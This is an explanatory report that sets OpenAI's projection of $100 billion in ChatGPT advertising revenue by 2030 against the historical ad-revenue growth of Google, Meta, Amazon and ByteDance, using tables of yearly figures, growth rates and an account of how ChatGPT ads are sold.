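# OpenAI's advertising revenue projection compared with the growth of Google's and Meta's advertising

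## What OpenAI projected and how ChatGPT advertising works

OpenAI makes ChatGPT, a chatbot with more than a billion weekly users, most of whom pay nothing. Until 2026 it made money from subscriptions and from businesses that paid to use its models. In February 2026 it began showing ads to people on ChatGPT's free plan and its cheapest paid plan, and by April it was telling investors to expect $100 billion a year from advertising by 2030. Google and Meta (called Facebook until 2021) built the two largest advertising businesses on the internet, so their past growth is the natural comparison for OpenAI's projection.

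### The projection

The yearly figures come from Axios' *OpenAI projects $100 billion in ad revenue by 2030* (2026), a news report of 9 April based on one unnamed source familiar with recent investor presentations. OpenAI had told investors to expect advertising revenue of $2.5 billion in 2026, $11 billion in 2027, $25 billion in 2028, $53 billion in 2029 and $100 billion in 2030. More than half of the five-year total of $191.5 billion would come in 2030, and a little over 1% in 2026, the only year whose projection anyone can check soon.

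The figures assume that OpenAI's products will reach 2.75 billion weekly users by 2030 and that OpenAI will capture a share of a global advertising market dominated by Google, Meta, Amazon and TikTok. Mobile Dev Memo's *How can ChatGPT reach $100BN in advertising revenue?* put weekly users at 920 million in April 2026, about a third of the 2030 figure. Readers can check the user assumption against actual numbers, but Axios gave no percentage for the market share. Without one, the second assumption comes close to restating the projection, because $100 billion of advertising revenue would be some share of the market in any case. Mobile Dev Memo also reported a forecast that yearly advertising revenue per user would rise from about $3.50 to $60.

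Google and Meta partly infer what people want from what they search for, look at and click on. People often tell a chatbot their goal outright, and Axios suggested that this could make chatbot ads unusually lucrative.

The Information, a technology news site, published its own account on the same day, based on documents. According to Muppidi's *OpenAI expects ads to generate ~$2.4B in 2026 revenue*, its figures were about $2.4 billion in 2026, nearly $11 billion in 2027 and about $102 billion in 2030, or 36% of OpenAI's total revenue that year. Martin Peers, a columnist at The Information, put total revenue at $284 billion in 2030, compared with $13 billion in 2025, which is consistent with the 36% share. In February, Ghaffary (2026), in *OpenAI forecasts its revenue will top $280 billion in 2030*, had already reported nearly the same 2030 total from a person familiar with the matter. There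 is therefore little doubt that the forecast exists and that these are its numbers, apart from some rounding or slight differences between versions of the documents.

OpenAI's earlier forecasts for the same group of users were much lower. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly plans to grow revenue from $4 billion to $174 billion* summarised documents from early 2025, before OpenAI had decided how to make money from free users. The company was weighing ordinary advertising against affiliate links, which earn a commission when a user clicks through and buys something. The amounts below are in billions of dollars. The early-2025 column covers "new products", a category that included all income from free users, so it is broader than advertising.

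| Year | New products, early 2025 (The Decoder) | Advertising, April 2026 (Axios) | Advertising, April 2026 (Muppidi) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 4 | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| 2027 | 8 | 11 | nearly 11 |
| 2028 | 10 | 25 | – |
| 2029 | 25 | 53 | – |
| 2030 | – | 100 | 102 |

Between the two versions, OpenAI lowered its projection for the current year and raised those for every later year, more than doubling the figures for 2028 and 2029. Other forecasts from the months in between also suggest that its expectations for advertising rose. In November 2025, *OpenAI projects 220 million paying ChatGPT users by 2030, The Information Reports* (Sultan, 2025) said that OpenAI expected about 20% of its revenue to come from new products such as shopping and advertising. By April, it expected 36% from advertising alone. In January 2026, The Information cited an earlier projection of $110 billion in total through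 2030 from users who do not pay, which presumably included shopping. The April advertising projection is 74% higher than that total, even though it excludes shopping. When OpenAI made the April projection, ChatGPT ads had been running for two months.

### How far to trust a leaked forecast

OpenAI prepared the forecast for investors it wanted to raise money from, so it is partly a plan and partly a sales document. In February, according to Ghaffary, the company was close to finishing the first phase of a funding round likely to bring in more than $100 billion, at a valuation that could exceed $850 billion. It was also preparing an initial public offering, the first sale of its shares on a stock exchange. According to EMARKETER's *OpenAI projects $2.5 billion in ad revenues this year*, the offering could come as early as the end of 2026, though OpenAI now plans it for 2027. A higher revenue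 forecast supports a higher share price in both the funding round and the offering. It also helps justify the roughly $600 billion that OpenAI told the same investors it would spend by 2030.

The source is anonymous, so outsiders cannot tell whether he or she also gains from a high valuation. Reporters have an interest too, as Peers admitted when he wrote that such documents "make for good stories". OpenAI did not immediately respond when Deborah Sophia of Reuters asked about the Axios figures. As a private company, it does not have to publish full accounts that outsiders could use to check them.

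Jim Chanos, an investor famous for betting against companies he thinks are overvalued, suggested in February that OpenAI's projections were maybe "just guesses". Peers quoted him with some sympathy and advised OpenAI to stop issuing long-range forecasts, asking how anyone could take a revenue figure for 2030 seriously. Peers thought $2.4 billion was ambitious for a product that had only begun testing in February, and that the figures for later years were even more ambitious. Three months earlier, in The Information, he had pointed out that advertising businesses usually take a long time to build. Netflix, for example, introduced ads in late 2022, and eMarketer expected it to earn only $3.26 billion from them in the United States in 2026.

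OpenAI's forecasting record gives the sceptics some support. Investor documents from 2024, which Fortune (2024) described, forecast total revenue of $11.6 billion for 2025, and the actual figure was higher, at about $13 billion. OpenAI also planned in those documents to raise the price of the basic ChatGPT subscription from $20 to $22 a month by the end of 2024, but it still cost $20 in 2025. In 2026 revenue fell short of the company's forecasts. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, relayed a Wall Street Journal report that total revenue at the end of November was running about 20% below internal expectations. Costs have been harder to predict than revenue. OpenAI had forecast that it would burn through $25 billion of cash in 2026, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Ran Through $3.7 Billion in Q1 2026*, and by December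 the expected amount was $45 billion.

Those revenue forecasts were off by 10 to 20% about a year out, for a company that already had products on sale. We can't infer much from them about how wrong a four-year forecast can be for a business that has barely started. OpenAI has also revised its long-range forecasts heavily, raising the one for total revenue in 2030 from $174 billion in early 2025 to $284 billion a year later. "Just guesses" is probably unfair to the 2026 advertising figure, which OpenAI projected after two months of sales. It is a fair enough description of the 2030 advertising figure, which is better read as a target.

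### What advertisers buy

Fidji Simo, OpenAI's chief executive of applications, announced the plan on 16 January 2026 in OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026). She also announced the American launch of ChatGPT Go, an $8-a-month subscription. The ads began on 9 February. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), logged-in adults in the United States would see them on the free and Go tiers, while the more expensive subscriptions and the business and education plans would have no ads. By the end of August, advertisers could reach users in more than 40 countries.

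An ad appears below ChatGPT's answer and shows the advertiser's name and logo, a headline, a short description, a picture and a link. OpenAI labels it as sponsored and promises that advertising does not influence the answer. Advertisers never see the conversation, only totals such as how many people viewed or clicked the ad. OpenAI does not show ads to users it believes are under 18, and at launch it also kept them away from topics such as health and politics. Free users can turn ads off but then get fewer messages a day.

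Nearly all of these rules limit what OpenAI can sell to advertisers. Advertisers cannot reach the subscribers who pay most, who probably also have the most to spend elsewhere, and some subjects on which companies spend heavily are off limits. Simo also wrote that OpenAI does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT and puts user trust ahead of revenue, commitments that are in tension with a $100 billion target.

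At first, advertisers could buy ChatGPT ads only at a price per thousand views, known as CPM (cost per mille). PPC Land's *ChatGPT Ads makes automated bidding the default in new ad groups* (2026) reported that this price was $60 at launch, with a minimum commitment of at least $200,000, and had fallen towards $25 by mid-April. At $25 per thousand, OpenAI would need 100 billion ad views to earn the $2.5 billion projected for 2026.

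On 5 May, OpenAI added payment per click and opened a website where any American business could buy ads without a salesperson (*New ways to buy ChatGPT ads*, 2026). It recommends that advertisers start with a maximum bid of $3 to $5 per click. At $4 a click, an ad needs about six clicks per thousand views to earn OpenAI as much as it would at $25 per thousand views. Paying per click also shifts risk from the advertiser to OpenAI, which earns nothing from an ad that nobody clicks.

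Advertisers on ChatGPT generally pay for views or clicks. Since June they have also been able to ask the system to aim for "conversions", meaning purchases, sign-ups or other actions on their own websites, but OpenAI's help page *Billing & Payment* states that "Ads are not billed per conversion". PPC Land did report a test from late May in which selected advertisers paid per action. By 31 August, most campaigns bid for clicks or aimed for conversions, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026).

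Mobile Dev Memo argued in April that OpenAI could not keep charging $60 per thousand views if it offered many more ads, and that big platforms raise their revenue per user by finding the people likely to buy. It roughly estimated that the ad product as it then stood would earn just over $1 billion a year if every free user in the world saw ads. By that estimate, OpenAI would need to improve the product, as well as expand to more countries, to reach even its projection for 2026.

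An auction decides which ad appears. Advertisers can describe the kinds of conversation in which their product would be relevant, but they do not buy exact keywords. OpenAI's system compares these descriptions and the ad itself with the current conversation and, if the user allows it, with past chats. Osmundson (2026) reported in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* that a custom language model tracks what the user wants over several turns of the conversation and runs the auction.

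In late October 2026 OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, a guide for advertisers, described the method as a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction". In the usual form of such an auction, the system multiplies each bid by the chance that the user will click. Suppose someone asks for dinner recipes. A meal-kit company bids $5 a click, and the system expects 1 click per 100 views, so showing its ad is worth 5 cents. A grocer bids only $3, but the system expects 2 clicks per 100 views, so showing its ad is worth 6 cents. The grocer wins and pays just enough to match the runner-up's 5 cents, which comes to $2.50 a click. Matching ads to users better therefore earns OpenAI more from the same space, even if no advertiser raises its bid.

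The details are still changing. On 10 November, Southern (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Ads Is Replacing Max Bid & Max CPC With Cost Targets* that average cost targets were replacing maximum bids. OpenAI sets the individual bids, so an advertiser with a target of $4 might pay $6 for one click and $2 for the next. By mid-November, OpenAI had also removed the sentence about the second-price auction from the guide.

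### Counting the revenue

Advertising revenue is what a company books from selling ads in a calendar year. Google's can be counted before or after traffic acquisition costs, which are its payments to sites that show its ads and to browsers and phone makers that send it users. If an advertiser pays $100 for ads on a partner's site and Google passes $70 to the partner, revenue is $100 before these costs and $30 after them, or net. Axios did not specify which version OpenAI's projection uses, but the difference is probably small so far because the ads appear inside ChatGPT itself.

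An annualised run rate is the revenue of a short period scaled up to twelve months. A business that takes in $250 million in one month has a run rate of $3 billion, even if it sold nothing in the eleven months before. The period can be a quarter, a month or a single day, and OpenAI declined to tell Forlini how it calculates its own run rate. A fast-growing business always has a run rate well above its revenue over the past year, and a good week can inflate it further. The $3 billion run rate that EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reported for ChatGPT ads in December came right after Cyber Monday, one of the busiest shopping days of the year. Axios called an earlier run rate, $100 million in the spring, "annual recurring revenue". That term fits subscriptions, which renew by default, better than ads, which an advertiser can stop buying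 at any time.

The compound annual growth rate is the constant yearly rate that would take revenue from its first amount to its last. It equals the last amount divided by the first, raised to the power of one over the number of years between them, minus one. If revenue grows from $100 million to $400 million in two years, it has quadrupled, and the square root of 4 is 2, so the rate is 100% a year, even if revenue didn't double in each year. OpenAI's projection has five yearly figures, for 2026 through 2030, but only four years of growth between them.

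## How many years Google and Meta took to reach the same revenue

OpenAI projects that its advertising revenue will grow from $2.5 billion in 2026 to $100 billion in 2030, a span of four years. Google first earned more than $2.5 billion from ads in 2004 and more than $100 billion in 2018, 14 years later. Meta took ten years, from 2011 to 2021. These amounts are not adjusted for inflation or for the smaller advertising market in which Google and Meta started.

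The size of the gap depends heavily on the starting point. Counting from each company's founding, OpenAI would reach $100 billion in advertising revenue after 15 years, compared with 17 for Meta and 20 for Google. For Google, at least, the gap changes little if we exclude the revenue from large businesses it bought and the money it passes on to other websites, which is much of its advertising revenue. Meta also bought large businesses, which might affect its comparison.

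### Advertising revenue since 2001

Google and Meta are public companies, so auditors check their yearly accounts. Google's figures come from its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2004), the prospectus for its first sale of shares, and from annual reports up to the *Annual Report on Form 10-K* (2026) of Alphabet, Google's parent company since 2015. Meta's figures for 2009 to 2011 come from its own prospectus, as reproduced in ClickZ's *Facebook IPO Reveals $3.1B in Ad Sales Last Year* (2012), and its later figures come from its annual reports. The amounts are in billions of dollars, and the "net" column subtracts traffic acquisition costs.

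| Year | Google | Google, net | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 0.07 | 0.07 | – |
| 2002 | 0.41 | 0.32 | – |
| 2003 | 1.4 | 0.89 | – |
| 2004 | 3.1 | 1.9 | – |
| 2005 | 6.1 | 4.0 | – |
| 2006 | 10.5 | 7.2 | – |
| 2007 | 16.4 | 11.5 | – |
| 2008 | 21.1 | 15.2 | – |
| 2009 | 22.9 | 16.7 | 0.76 |
| 2010 | 28.2 | 20.9 | 1.9 |
| 2011 | 36.5 | 27.7 | 3.2 |
| 2012 | 43.7 | 32.7 | 4.3 |
| 2013 | 50.5 | 38.3 | 7.0 |
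| 2014 | 59.1 | 45.6 | 11.5 |
| 2015 | 67.4 | 53.0 | 17.1 |
| 2016 | 79.4 | 62.6 | 26.9 |
| 2017 | 95.4 | 73.7 | 39.9 |
| 2018 | 116.3 | 89.6 | 55.0 |
| 2019 | 134.8 | 104.7 | 69.7 |
| 2020 | 146.9 | 114.1 | 84.2 |
| 2021 | 209.5 | 163.9 | 114.9 |
| 2022 | 224.5 | 175.5 | 113.6 |
| 2023 | 237.9 | 187.0 | 131.9 |
| 2024 | 264.6 | 209.7 | 160.6 |
| 2025 | 294.7 | 234.8 | 196.2 |

Google changed how it reported advertising revenue in 2004, so its earliest figures are easy to misread. Its April 2004 prospectus put advertising revenue for 2003 at $917 million, after subtracting the partner sites' share. Google's *Form 10-K for the fiscal year ended December 31, 2005* lists $1,421 million for 2003, because Google's later reports include that share.

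The two figures for 2003 differ by $504 million, slightly less than the $526.5 million of traffic acquisition costs that Google reported for that year. The remaining $22 million or so comes from deals in which Google paid partners more than their ads brought in, an excess it had already booked as a cost. Comparing the prospectus figure for 2003 with a later report's figure for 2004 makes advertising revenue appear to have more than tripled in a year, when it slightly more than doubled.

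Comparing total revenue can also mislead, because it includes income from sources other than advertising. Alphabet's total revenue passed $100 billion in 2017, a year before its advertising revenue did. Meta's revenue was $3.7 billion in 2011, including $557 million from payments and other fees. According to infoDOCKET's *A Selection of Fast Facts and Stats Found in the Facebook IPO* (2012), advertising fell from 98% of Meta's revenue in 2009 to 85% in 2011.

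### The years to each amount

The next table gives the first full year in which each company earned at least the amount in OpenAI's projection. The number in brackets is how many years the company took to get there from the previous amount.

| Advertising revenue | Google | Meta | OpenAI's projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.5 billion | 2004 | 2011 | 2026 |
| $11 billion | 2007 (3) | 2014 (3) | 2027 (1) |
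| $25 billion | 2010 (3) | 2016 (2) | 2028 (1) |
| $53 billion | 2014 (4) | 2018 (2) | 2029 (1) |
| $100 billion | 2018 (4) | 2021 (3) | 2030 (1) |
| Total years | 14 | 10 | 4 |

OpenAI projects that each step from one revenue level to the next will take one year. Meta's quickest steps, from $11 billion to $25 billion and from $25 billion to $53 billion, took two years each, and its longest, the first and last, took three years each. Google's longest steps were its last two, which took four years each.

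Counting in whole years can mislead when a company narrowly misses an amount. Google earned $10.5 billion in 2006, according to its 2007 annual report. That was about half a billion short of $11 billion, so 2007 counts as the year it reached that amount. Google also came close to $53 billion in 2013 and $100 billion in 2017.

The time each company took can be estimated more precisely by assuming that its revenue over the preceding twelve months grew at a steady rate between year-ends. On that basis, Google took 13.5 years and Meta almost exactly ten. Google's last two steps took about 3.9 years each. Meta's first step, from $2.5 billion to $11 billion, was its longest, at about 3.4 years. Rounding therefore explains very little of the difference between these totals and OpenAI's projected four years.

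The financial crisis caused some of Google's delay. It came during the step from $11 billion to $25 billion, and advertising revenue rose by less than $2 billion in 2009. The average price of a click fell by about 7% that year, and Google said in its *Form 10-K* for 2010 that it believed advertisers had lowered their bids because each click was bringing them fewer sales. The steps after 2010 took even longer, although the United States had no recession during them. In its report for 2005, Google had warned investors to expect slower growth as competition increased and its revenue grew.

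OpenAI projects that its advertising revenue will rise by $8.5 billion in 2027, then by $14 billion, $28 billion and $47 billion in the following three years. Google has added $47 billion or more in a single year only once, in 2021, when its advertising revenue rose by almost $63 billion during the recovery from the pandemic. That increase was from a base of $147 billion, while OpenAI would start 2030 from $53 billion. Meta has never added that much, and its largest increase was about $36 billion, in 2025.

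Four years after first exceeding $2.5 billion in annual advertising revenue, Google made $21.1 billion (in 2008) and Meta made $17.1 billion (in 2015). OpenAI's projected $100 billion would be nearly five times Google's amount and nearly six times Meta's. If OpenAI reached $2.5 billion in 2026 and then took as long as Meta did to reach $100 billion, it would get there in 2036, or in 2040 if it took as long as Google.

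### When the clock starts

Counting from the year a company earns $2.5 billion from ads leaves out what it did before then. The table below shows how many years it took to reach $100 billion from five possible starting points, with the starting year in brackets.

| Start of the clock | Google, to 2018 | Meta, to 2021 | OpenAI, to 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding of the company | 20 (1998) | 17 (2004) | 15 (2015) |
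| Opening of the main product | 20 (1998) | 17 (2004) | 8 (2022) |
| First ad | 18 (2000) | 17 (2004) | 4 (2026) |
| Self-service ad system | 18 (2000) | 14 (2007) | 4 (2026) |
| First year with $2.5 billion from ads | 14 (2004) | 10 (2011) | 4 (2026) |

Counting from each company's founding is a weak comparison, because OpenAI began as a non-profit research laboratory and had no mass-market product for its first seven years. Google opened its search engine to the public, and Meta its social network, at about the time they were founded. Counted this way, OpenAI would reach the same revenue only two years faster than Meta, which makes the projection look ordinary. The years OpenAI spent building language models may explain why it has an audience now, but they are little help in judging how fast it can sell ads.

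OpenAI looks fastest when we count from each company's first ad. It projects that it will reach $100 billion of yearly advertising revenue in four years. Google needed 18 years and Meta 17, or 14 if we ignore the simple ads Meta sold before it opened its self-service system in 2007. Four years after Google's first ad in 2000 and Meta's self-service launch in 2007, each company had just over $3 billion of yearly advertising revenue.

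This starting point favours OpenAI because it leaves out the years in which ChatGPT gathered its audience. ChatGPT launched in November 2022, had hundreds of millions of users before it showed an ad, and had about 920 million weekly users by April 2026. Google and Meta built their audiences and their advertising businesses largely at the same time. In *Amendment No. 4 to Registration Statement on Form S-1* (2012), a revised prospectus, Meta, then called Facebook, reported 680 million monthly users in March 2011 and 901 million in March 2012, by which time it had been selling ads of some kind for eight years.

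ChatGPT's audience in its first months of advertising was therefore at least as large as Meta's around the time Meta first passed $2.5 billion. It was probably larger, because Meta's monthly count includes people who visit only once a month, many of whom would be missing from a weekly count like ChatGPT's. OpenAI already had these users when it began selling ads, although it could not offer advertisers the whole audience immediately.

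Arriving late also lets OpenAI copy what earlier companies did. Google sold its first text ads in early 2000 through its own salespeople, who charged by the number of views. At the end of that year it opened AdWords, where advertisers could buy ads online without a salesperson, and from early 2002 AdWords customers paid only for clicks. In its prospectus, Google partly credited the new pricing for a large increase in advertisers. Its advertising revenue rose from $67 million in 2001 to $411 million in 2002. OpenAI also began by charging for views, but within three months of its first ad it had added a self-service website and payment per click, changes that took Google two years.

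That should help OpenAI reach its first few billion dollars sooner than Google did. It is less clear that it will shorten the time from $25 billion to $100 billion. Google had been running ad auctions for years when it reached $25 billion, and it still took eight more years to reach $100 billion.

Published comparisons do not always count from the same point for both companies. Cafetech in English's *OpenAI’s ambitious (and unrealistic?) advertising targets* (2026) put the time to $100 billion of advertising revenue at 15 years for Google and 14 for Meta, without giving the starting dates. Meta reached that level in 2021, so a 14-year count starts in 2007, when it introduced its self-service system. Google reached it in 2018, so a 15-year count starts in 2003, when it began placing ads beside articles and other content on partner sites, three years after its first ad. Counted from each company's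 first ad, the times would be 18 years for Google and 17 for Meta. The newsletter's conclusion that OpenAI's trajectory would be unprecedented holds either way.

In *Comparing OpenAI's Ad Platform to Early Google and Facebook Growth* (2026), John Battelle, who wrote a history of Google's rise, started his comparison at the launch of AdWords for Google and the 2006 launch of the News Feed for Meta. He estimated in early September that OpenAI would collect about $0.5 billion in its first full year of advertising. That was more than three times Google's first year, which he put at $169 million after adjusting for inflation, and more than six times Meta's $80 million.

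Battelle's figure for Google looks too high for advertising alone. Google earned $67 million from ads in 2001, and prices have not quite doubled since then. His figure is closer to Google's total revenue that year, adjusted for inflation. That total was $86 million before adjustment and included fees for licensing its search engine. Correcting this would make OpenAI's start look even stronger.

Battelle then applied Google's early growth rates to OpenAI's first-year advertising revenue, which he estimated at $0.5 billion. At those rates, OpenAI would earn $33 billion in its fifth year, $67 billion less than the projected $100 billion. That is still more than the $21.1 billion Google earned four years after passing $2.5 billion, even though Battelle started from a much smaller figure, because Google's revenue grew fastest in percentage terms when it was small. The result depends heavily on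 the $0.5 billion estimate, which he made before the advertising run rate reached the $3 billion reported in December.

Of the five starting points, the first year with $2.5 billion is the most useful for judging the projection, because it compares the companies at the same advertising revenue and, in Meta's case, with a similar audience. It leaves out how quickly OpenAI reaches that amount, but that speed is separate from the growth the projection requires afterwards. For Meta, starting when its audience reached 900 million would give almost the same answer (nine years, from early 2012 to 2021).

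OpenAI has to earn $2.5 billion from advertising in 2026 for the count of years to start then. If it falls short, the count can start in 2027 at the earliest, which would leave at most three years to reach the 2030 target, compared with the ten years Meta took for the same growth.

### What the totals include

Google's annual advertising revenue passed $2.5 billion in 2004. Almost half of that year's advertising revenue came from ads on other companies' websites, and Google kept only a small part of that money. Its traffic acquisition costs were $1.2 billion, or 39% of advertising revenue, which left $1.9 billion, less than OpenAI projects for 2026.

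In 2014, Google earned $14 billion from ads on partner sites and paid the partners $9.9 billion of it, or about 71%. It paid another $3.6 billion to companies that sent users to its search engine. Partner sites' share of Google's advertising revenue has fallen since then, to 10% in 2025. Total traffic acquisition costs that year were 20.3% of advertising revenue.

OpenAI has no real counterpart to these partner sites so far, so two narrower measures of Google's revenue may be fairer comparisons. One subtracts all traffic acquisition costs, and the other counts only ads on Google's own sites, including YouTube.

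| Google's advertising revenue | $2.5 billion | $11 billion | $25 billion | $53 billion | $100 billion | Total years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2004 | 2007 | 2010 | 2014 | 2018 | 14 |
| Net of traffic acquisition costs | 2005 | 2007 | 2011 | 2015 | 2019 | 14 |
| Own sites only | 2005 | 2008 | 2011 | 2016 | 2019 | 14 |

Under both narrower measures, revenue reaches the first and last amounts a year later, so the total stays at 14 years. The times between successive amounts change slightly. Net revenue passed $53 billion in 2015 by less than $0.1 billion, so it could easily have reached that amount a year later.

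The net figures still include money that Google pays to many of the people and companies whose videos carry ads on YouTube, because Alphabet records those payments as content acquisition costs, separately from traffic acquisition costs. OpenAI could have similar costs if it paid publishers a share of the revenue from ads next to answers that draw on their work, or paid phone makers to send it users. If the $100 billion is the amount before any such payments, Google's full revenue is the right comparison.

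Google's and Meta's advertising revenue includes sales from businesses they bought, which complicates the comparison. Google bought YouTube in late 2006, and YouTube's ads brought in $40.4 billion in 2025, about 14% of Google's advertising revenue. Google also got some of its technology for ads on partner sites by buying companies such as DoubleClick in 2008 and AdMob in 2010. Meta bought Instagram in 2012, a year after Meta's advertising revenue first passed $2.5 billion.

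Without YouTube, Google's advertising revenue still passed $100 billion in 2018. YouTube earned about $11 billion from ads that year, and the rest of Google's advertising earned about $105 billion. The narrowest measure excludes both YouTube and partner sites, and is probably the closest match to ads in a single chatbot. On that measure, Google passed $2.5 billion in 2005 and $100 billion in 2020, 15 years later.

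For Meta the change would be larger. The company does not report Instagram's revenue separately in its annual accounts, but its total advertising revenue in 2021 was $115 billion. Instagram almost certainly earned more than $15 billion of that, so without it the Facebook network would have needed more than ten years to reach $100 billion.

There is a good case for leaving these businesses in. YouTube and Instagram earned little or nothing from ads when Google and Meta bought them, and the buyers used their own salespeople, advertisers and technology to turn them into large advertising businesses. OpenAI's projection also covers the whole company. Its assumption about weekly users applies to all of OpenAI's products combined, and the reported figures don't rule out revenue from products it has yet to launch or buy.

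## The growth rate the projection needs, and who has matched it

OpenAI's advertising revenue would have to grow fortyfold to go from $2.5 billion in 2026 to $100 billion in 2030, a compound annual growth rate of about 151%. Google grew faster than that in its first few years of selling ads, when its revenue was tiny. Neither Google nor Meta came close to that rate once its advertising revenue reached about $2.5 billion a year.

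OpenAI's advertising revenue would multiply by 4.4 in 2027, 2.3 in 2028, 2.1 in 2029 and 1.9 in 2030. The 2027 multiple is so high partly because revenue started from zero. ChatGPT ads began in February 2026 in one country, so the 2026 total includes months in which OpenAI sold very little. If monthly revenue rose from nothing by the same number of dollars every month, the second year's total would be nearly three times the first year's. The three years after 2027 are a better test. Revenue would have to grow from $11 billion to $100 billion in that time, which is a ninefold increase, or 109% a year.

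The 151% also depends on what OpenAI earns from ads in 2026. If it earned $1 billion instead of $2.5 billion, its ad revenue would need to grow 216% a year to reach the same target. If it earned $0.5 billion, the required growth would be 276% a year.

### Growth by age and by size

We can judge the 151% growth rate against how fast Google's and Meta's advertising businesses grew when they were as young as OpenAI's, or when they had about as much revenue. The two comparisons lead to different conclusions. Amounts in the table are in billions of dollars.

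| Advertising revenue | Start | Four years later | Multiple | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's projection | 2.5 (2026) | 100 (2030) | 40 | 151% |
| Google, early years | 0.07 (2001) | 6.1 (2005) | about 90 | 209% |
| Meta, early years | 0.76 (2009) | 7.0 (2013) | 9 | 74% |
| Google, similar revenue | 3.1 (2004) | 21.1 (2008) | 6.7 | 61% |
| Meta, similar revenue | 3.2 (2011) | 17.1 (2015) | 5.4 | 53% |

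If OpenAI started from $2.5 billion in ad revenue and matched Google's growth from 2001 to 2005, it would earn roughly $225 billion from ads in 2030, more than Meta did in 2025. It would earn about $17 billion if it matched Google's growth from 2004 to 2008, and about $14 billion if it matched Meta's from 2011 to 2015.

Google's revenue multiplied by about 6.1, 3.5, 2.2 and 1.9 in the four years after 2001. OpenAI's projection follows a similar pattern, with very fast growth in the first year that then slows to just under doubling. This is how a very young advertising business grows, but the projection starts from 37 times Google's 2001 revenue.

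Battelle also compared the companies by age when he calculated that OpenAI would end up $67 billion short of its target if it repeated Google's early growth. The shortfall comes entirely from his lower starting amount. He estimated that OpenAI would earn $0.5 billion in its first year, and reaching $33 billion four years later would take 66-fold growth, or 185% a year. OpenAI's projection requires slower growth, at 151% a year, because it starts from $2.5 billion. Growing 66-fold from that amount would produce $165 billion. Battelle is in effect warning that OpenAI might earn far less than $2.5 billion in its first year.

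Battelle's choice of starting years also affects the result, especially for Meta. His first full year for Google is 2001, as in the table, but he counted Meta from 2006, three years earlier than the table does. The inflation-adjusted $80 million he gave for Meta's first year would have been roughly $50 million at the time. If that was revenue for 2006, Meta's advertising grew a little under fortyfold by 2010, about as much as OpenAI projects. Counted from 2009, it grew only ninefold in four years.

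An earlier post by Battelle (2025) compared total revenue, using starting amounts closer to OpenAI's, and found much slower growth at Google and Facebook. At the time, OpenAI expected its revenue to rise from less than $4 billion in 2024 to $129 billion in 2029, or more than 100% a year. Google's had grown from $1.5 billion to $21 billion in five years, about 70% a year, and Facebook's from $3.7 billion to $26 billion, a little under 50% a year.

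### Why growth slows as revenue rises

A small advertising business can double by signing up a few thousand more advertisers. Google needed $3 billion of extra revenue to nearly double in 2005, and OpenAI would need $47 billion to nearly double in 2030. The advertisers who gain most from a new kind of ad also tend to buy it first, so later growth has to come from companies that gain less or from existing customers spending more.

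Some of the biggest improvements can happen only once. Google's revenue grew sixfold in 2002, the year it introduced pay-per-click pricing to AdWords. OpenAI has already made the same change, and much of the resulting growth will have happened by the end of 2027. The audience can't grow at the same rate forever either. OpenAI assumes it will have 2.75 billion weekly users in 2030, only three times as many as in April 2026.

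There is also a statistical reason, called regression toward the mean. A company that has just had an extraordinary year has usually had some good luck as well as a good product, and the luck may not last, so its next year is likely to be closer to the average.

For these reasons, revenue is the fairer basis for comparison from 2027 onwards. Meta's advertising revenue grew by 49% in the year after it was about $27 billion, and Google's grew by 29% from a similar amount. OpenAI projects growth of 112% from $25 billion. From a little over $50 billion, Google's advertising revenue grew by 17% and Meta's by 27%, while OpenAI projects growth of 89%.

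Comparing by revenue is less fair for 2027. Google and Meta had been selling ads for several years when they reached $2.5 billion, and had already made many of the easy improvements. OpenAI would reach that amount in its first year of selling ads, with most countries and many advertisers still to add. That could well justify faster growth than Google's or Meta's for a year or two. It is harder to see why OpenAI would still be growing faster in 2030, when its advertising business would be as old as Google's was in 2004 and earn over 30 times as much as Google's did then. The larger advertising market that OpenAI has entered may help, but its effect needs a separate calculation.

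### The fastest growth elsewhere

Google and Meta grew much faster than almost any other large company. According to BNN Bloomberg's *How Facebook became one of the fastest growing companies in U.S. history*, nearly 60 companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, had more than $50 billion of yearly revenue, but only Facebook and Alphabet had reached that level in less than 15 years. To meet its projection, OpenAI would have to grow much faster than both.

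Amazon, like OpenAI, had a huge audience before it built a large advertising business, so it may be a better match than either in that respect. But it sells ads mostly to companies that want shoppers on its site to see their products. It reported advertising revenue of $12.6 billion in 2019 and $37.7 billion in 2022, a period that included the pandemic boom in online shopping. The next table compares growth over three years from about $11 billion, with amounts in billions of dollars.

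| Advertising revenue | Start | Three years later | Multiple | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's projection | 11 (2027) | 100 (2030) | 9.1 | 109% |
| Meta | 11.5 (2014) | 39.9 (2017) | 3.5 | 51% |
| Amazon | 12.6 (2019) | 37.7 (2022) | 3.0 | 44% |
| Google | 10.5 (2006) | 22.9 (2009) | 2.2 | 30% |

Amazon's advertising revenue grew more slowly than Meta's from this size, even though Amazon already had an audience and detailed records of what people buy. An existing audience evidently doesn't guarantee growth of 100% a year.

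ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, comes closest to OpenAI's projection. It is private, so outsiders have only partial figures. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, estimated that ByteDance's total revenue grew from $1 billion in 2017 to $100 billion in 2023. That is growth of 115% a year for six years. The same increase took Facebook 11 years, Google 14 and Amazon 18.

According to a 2021 memo to staff, ByteDance's total revenue rose 111% in 2020, from about $16 billion to $34.3 billion. Most of its revenue came from advertising at the time. So at least one company that relies on ads has more than doubled its revenue in a year from a base larger than the roughly $11 billion OpenAI projects for 2028.

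ByteDance did not keep up that pace. Its revenue grew from about $16 billion in 2019 to $100 billion in 2023, a little under 60% a year. OpenAI would start lower and reach $100 billion in three years instead of four. ByteDance's total also includes online shopping and gifts viewers buy for livestreamers, so its advertising revenue alone must have taken longer to reach $100 billion.

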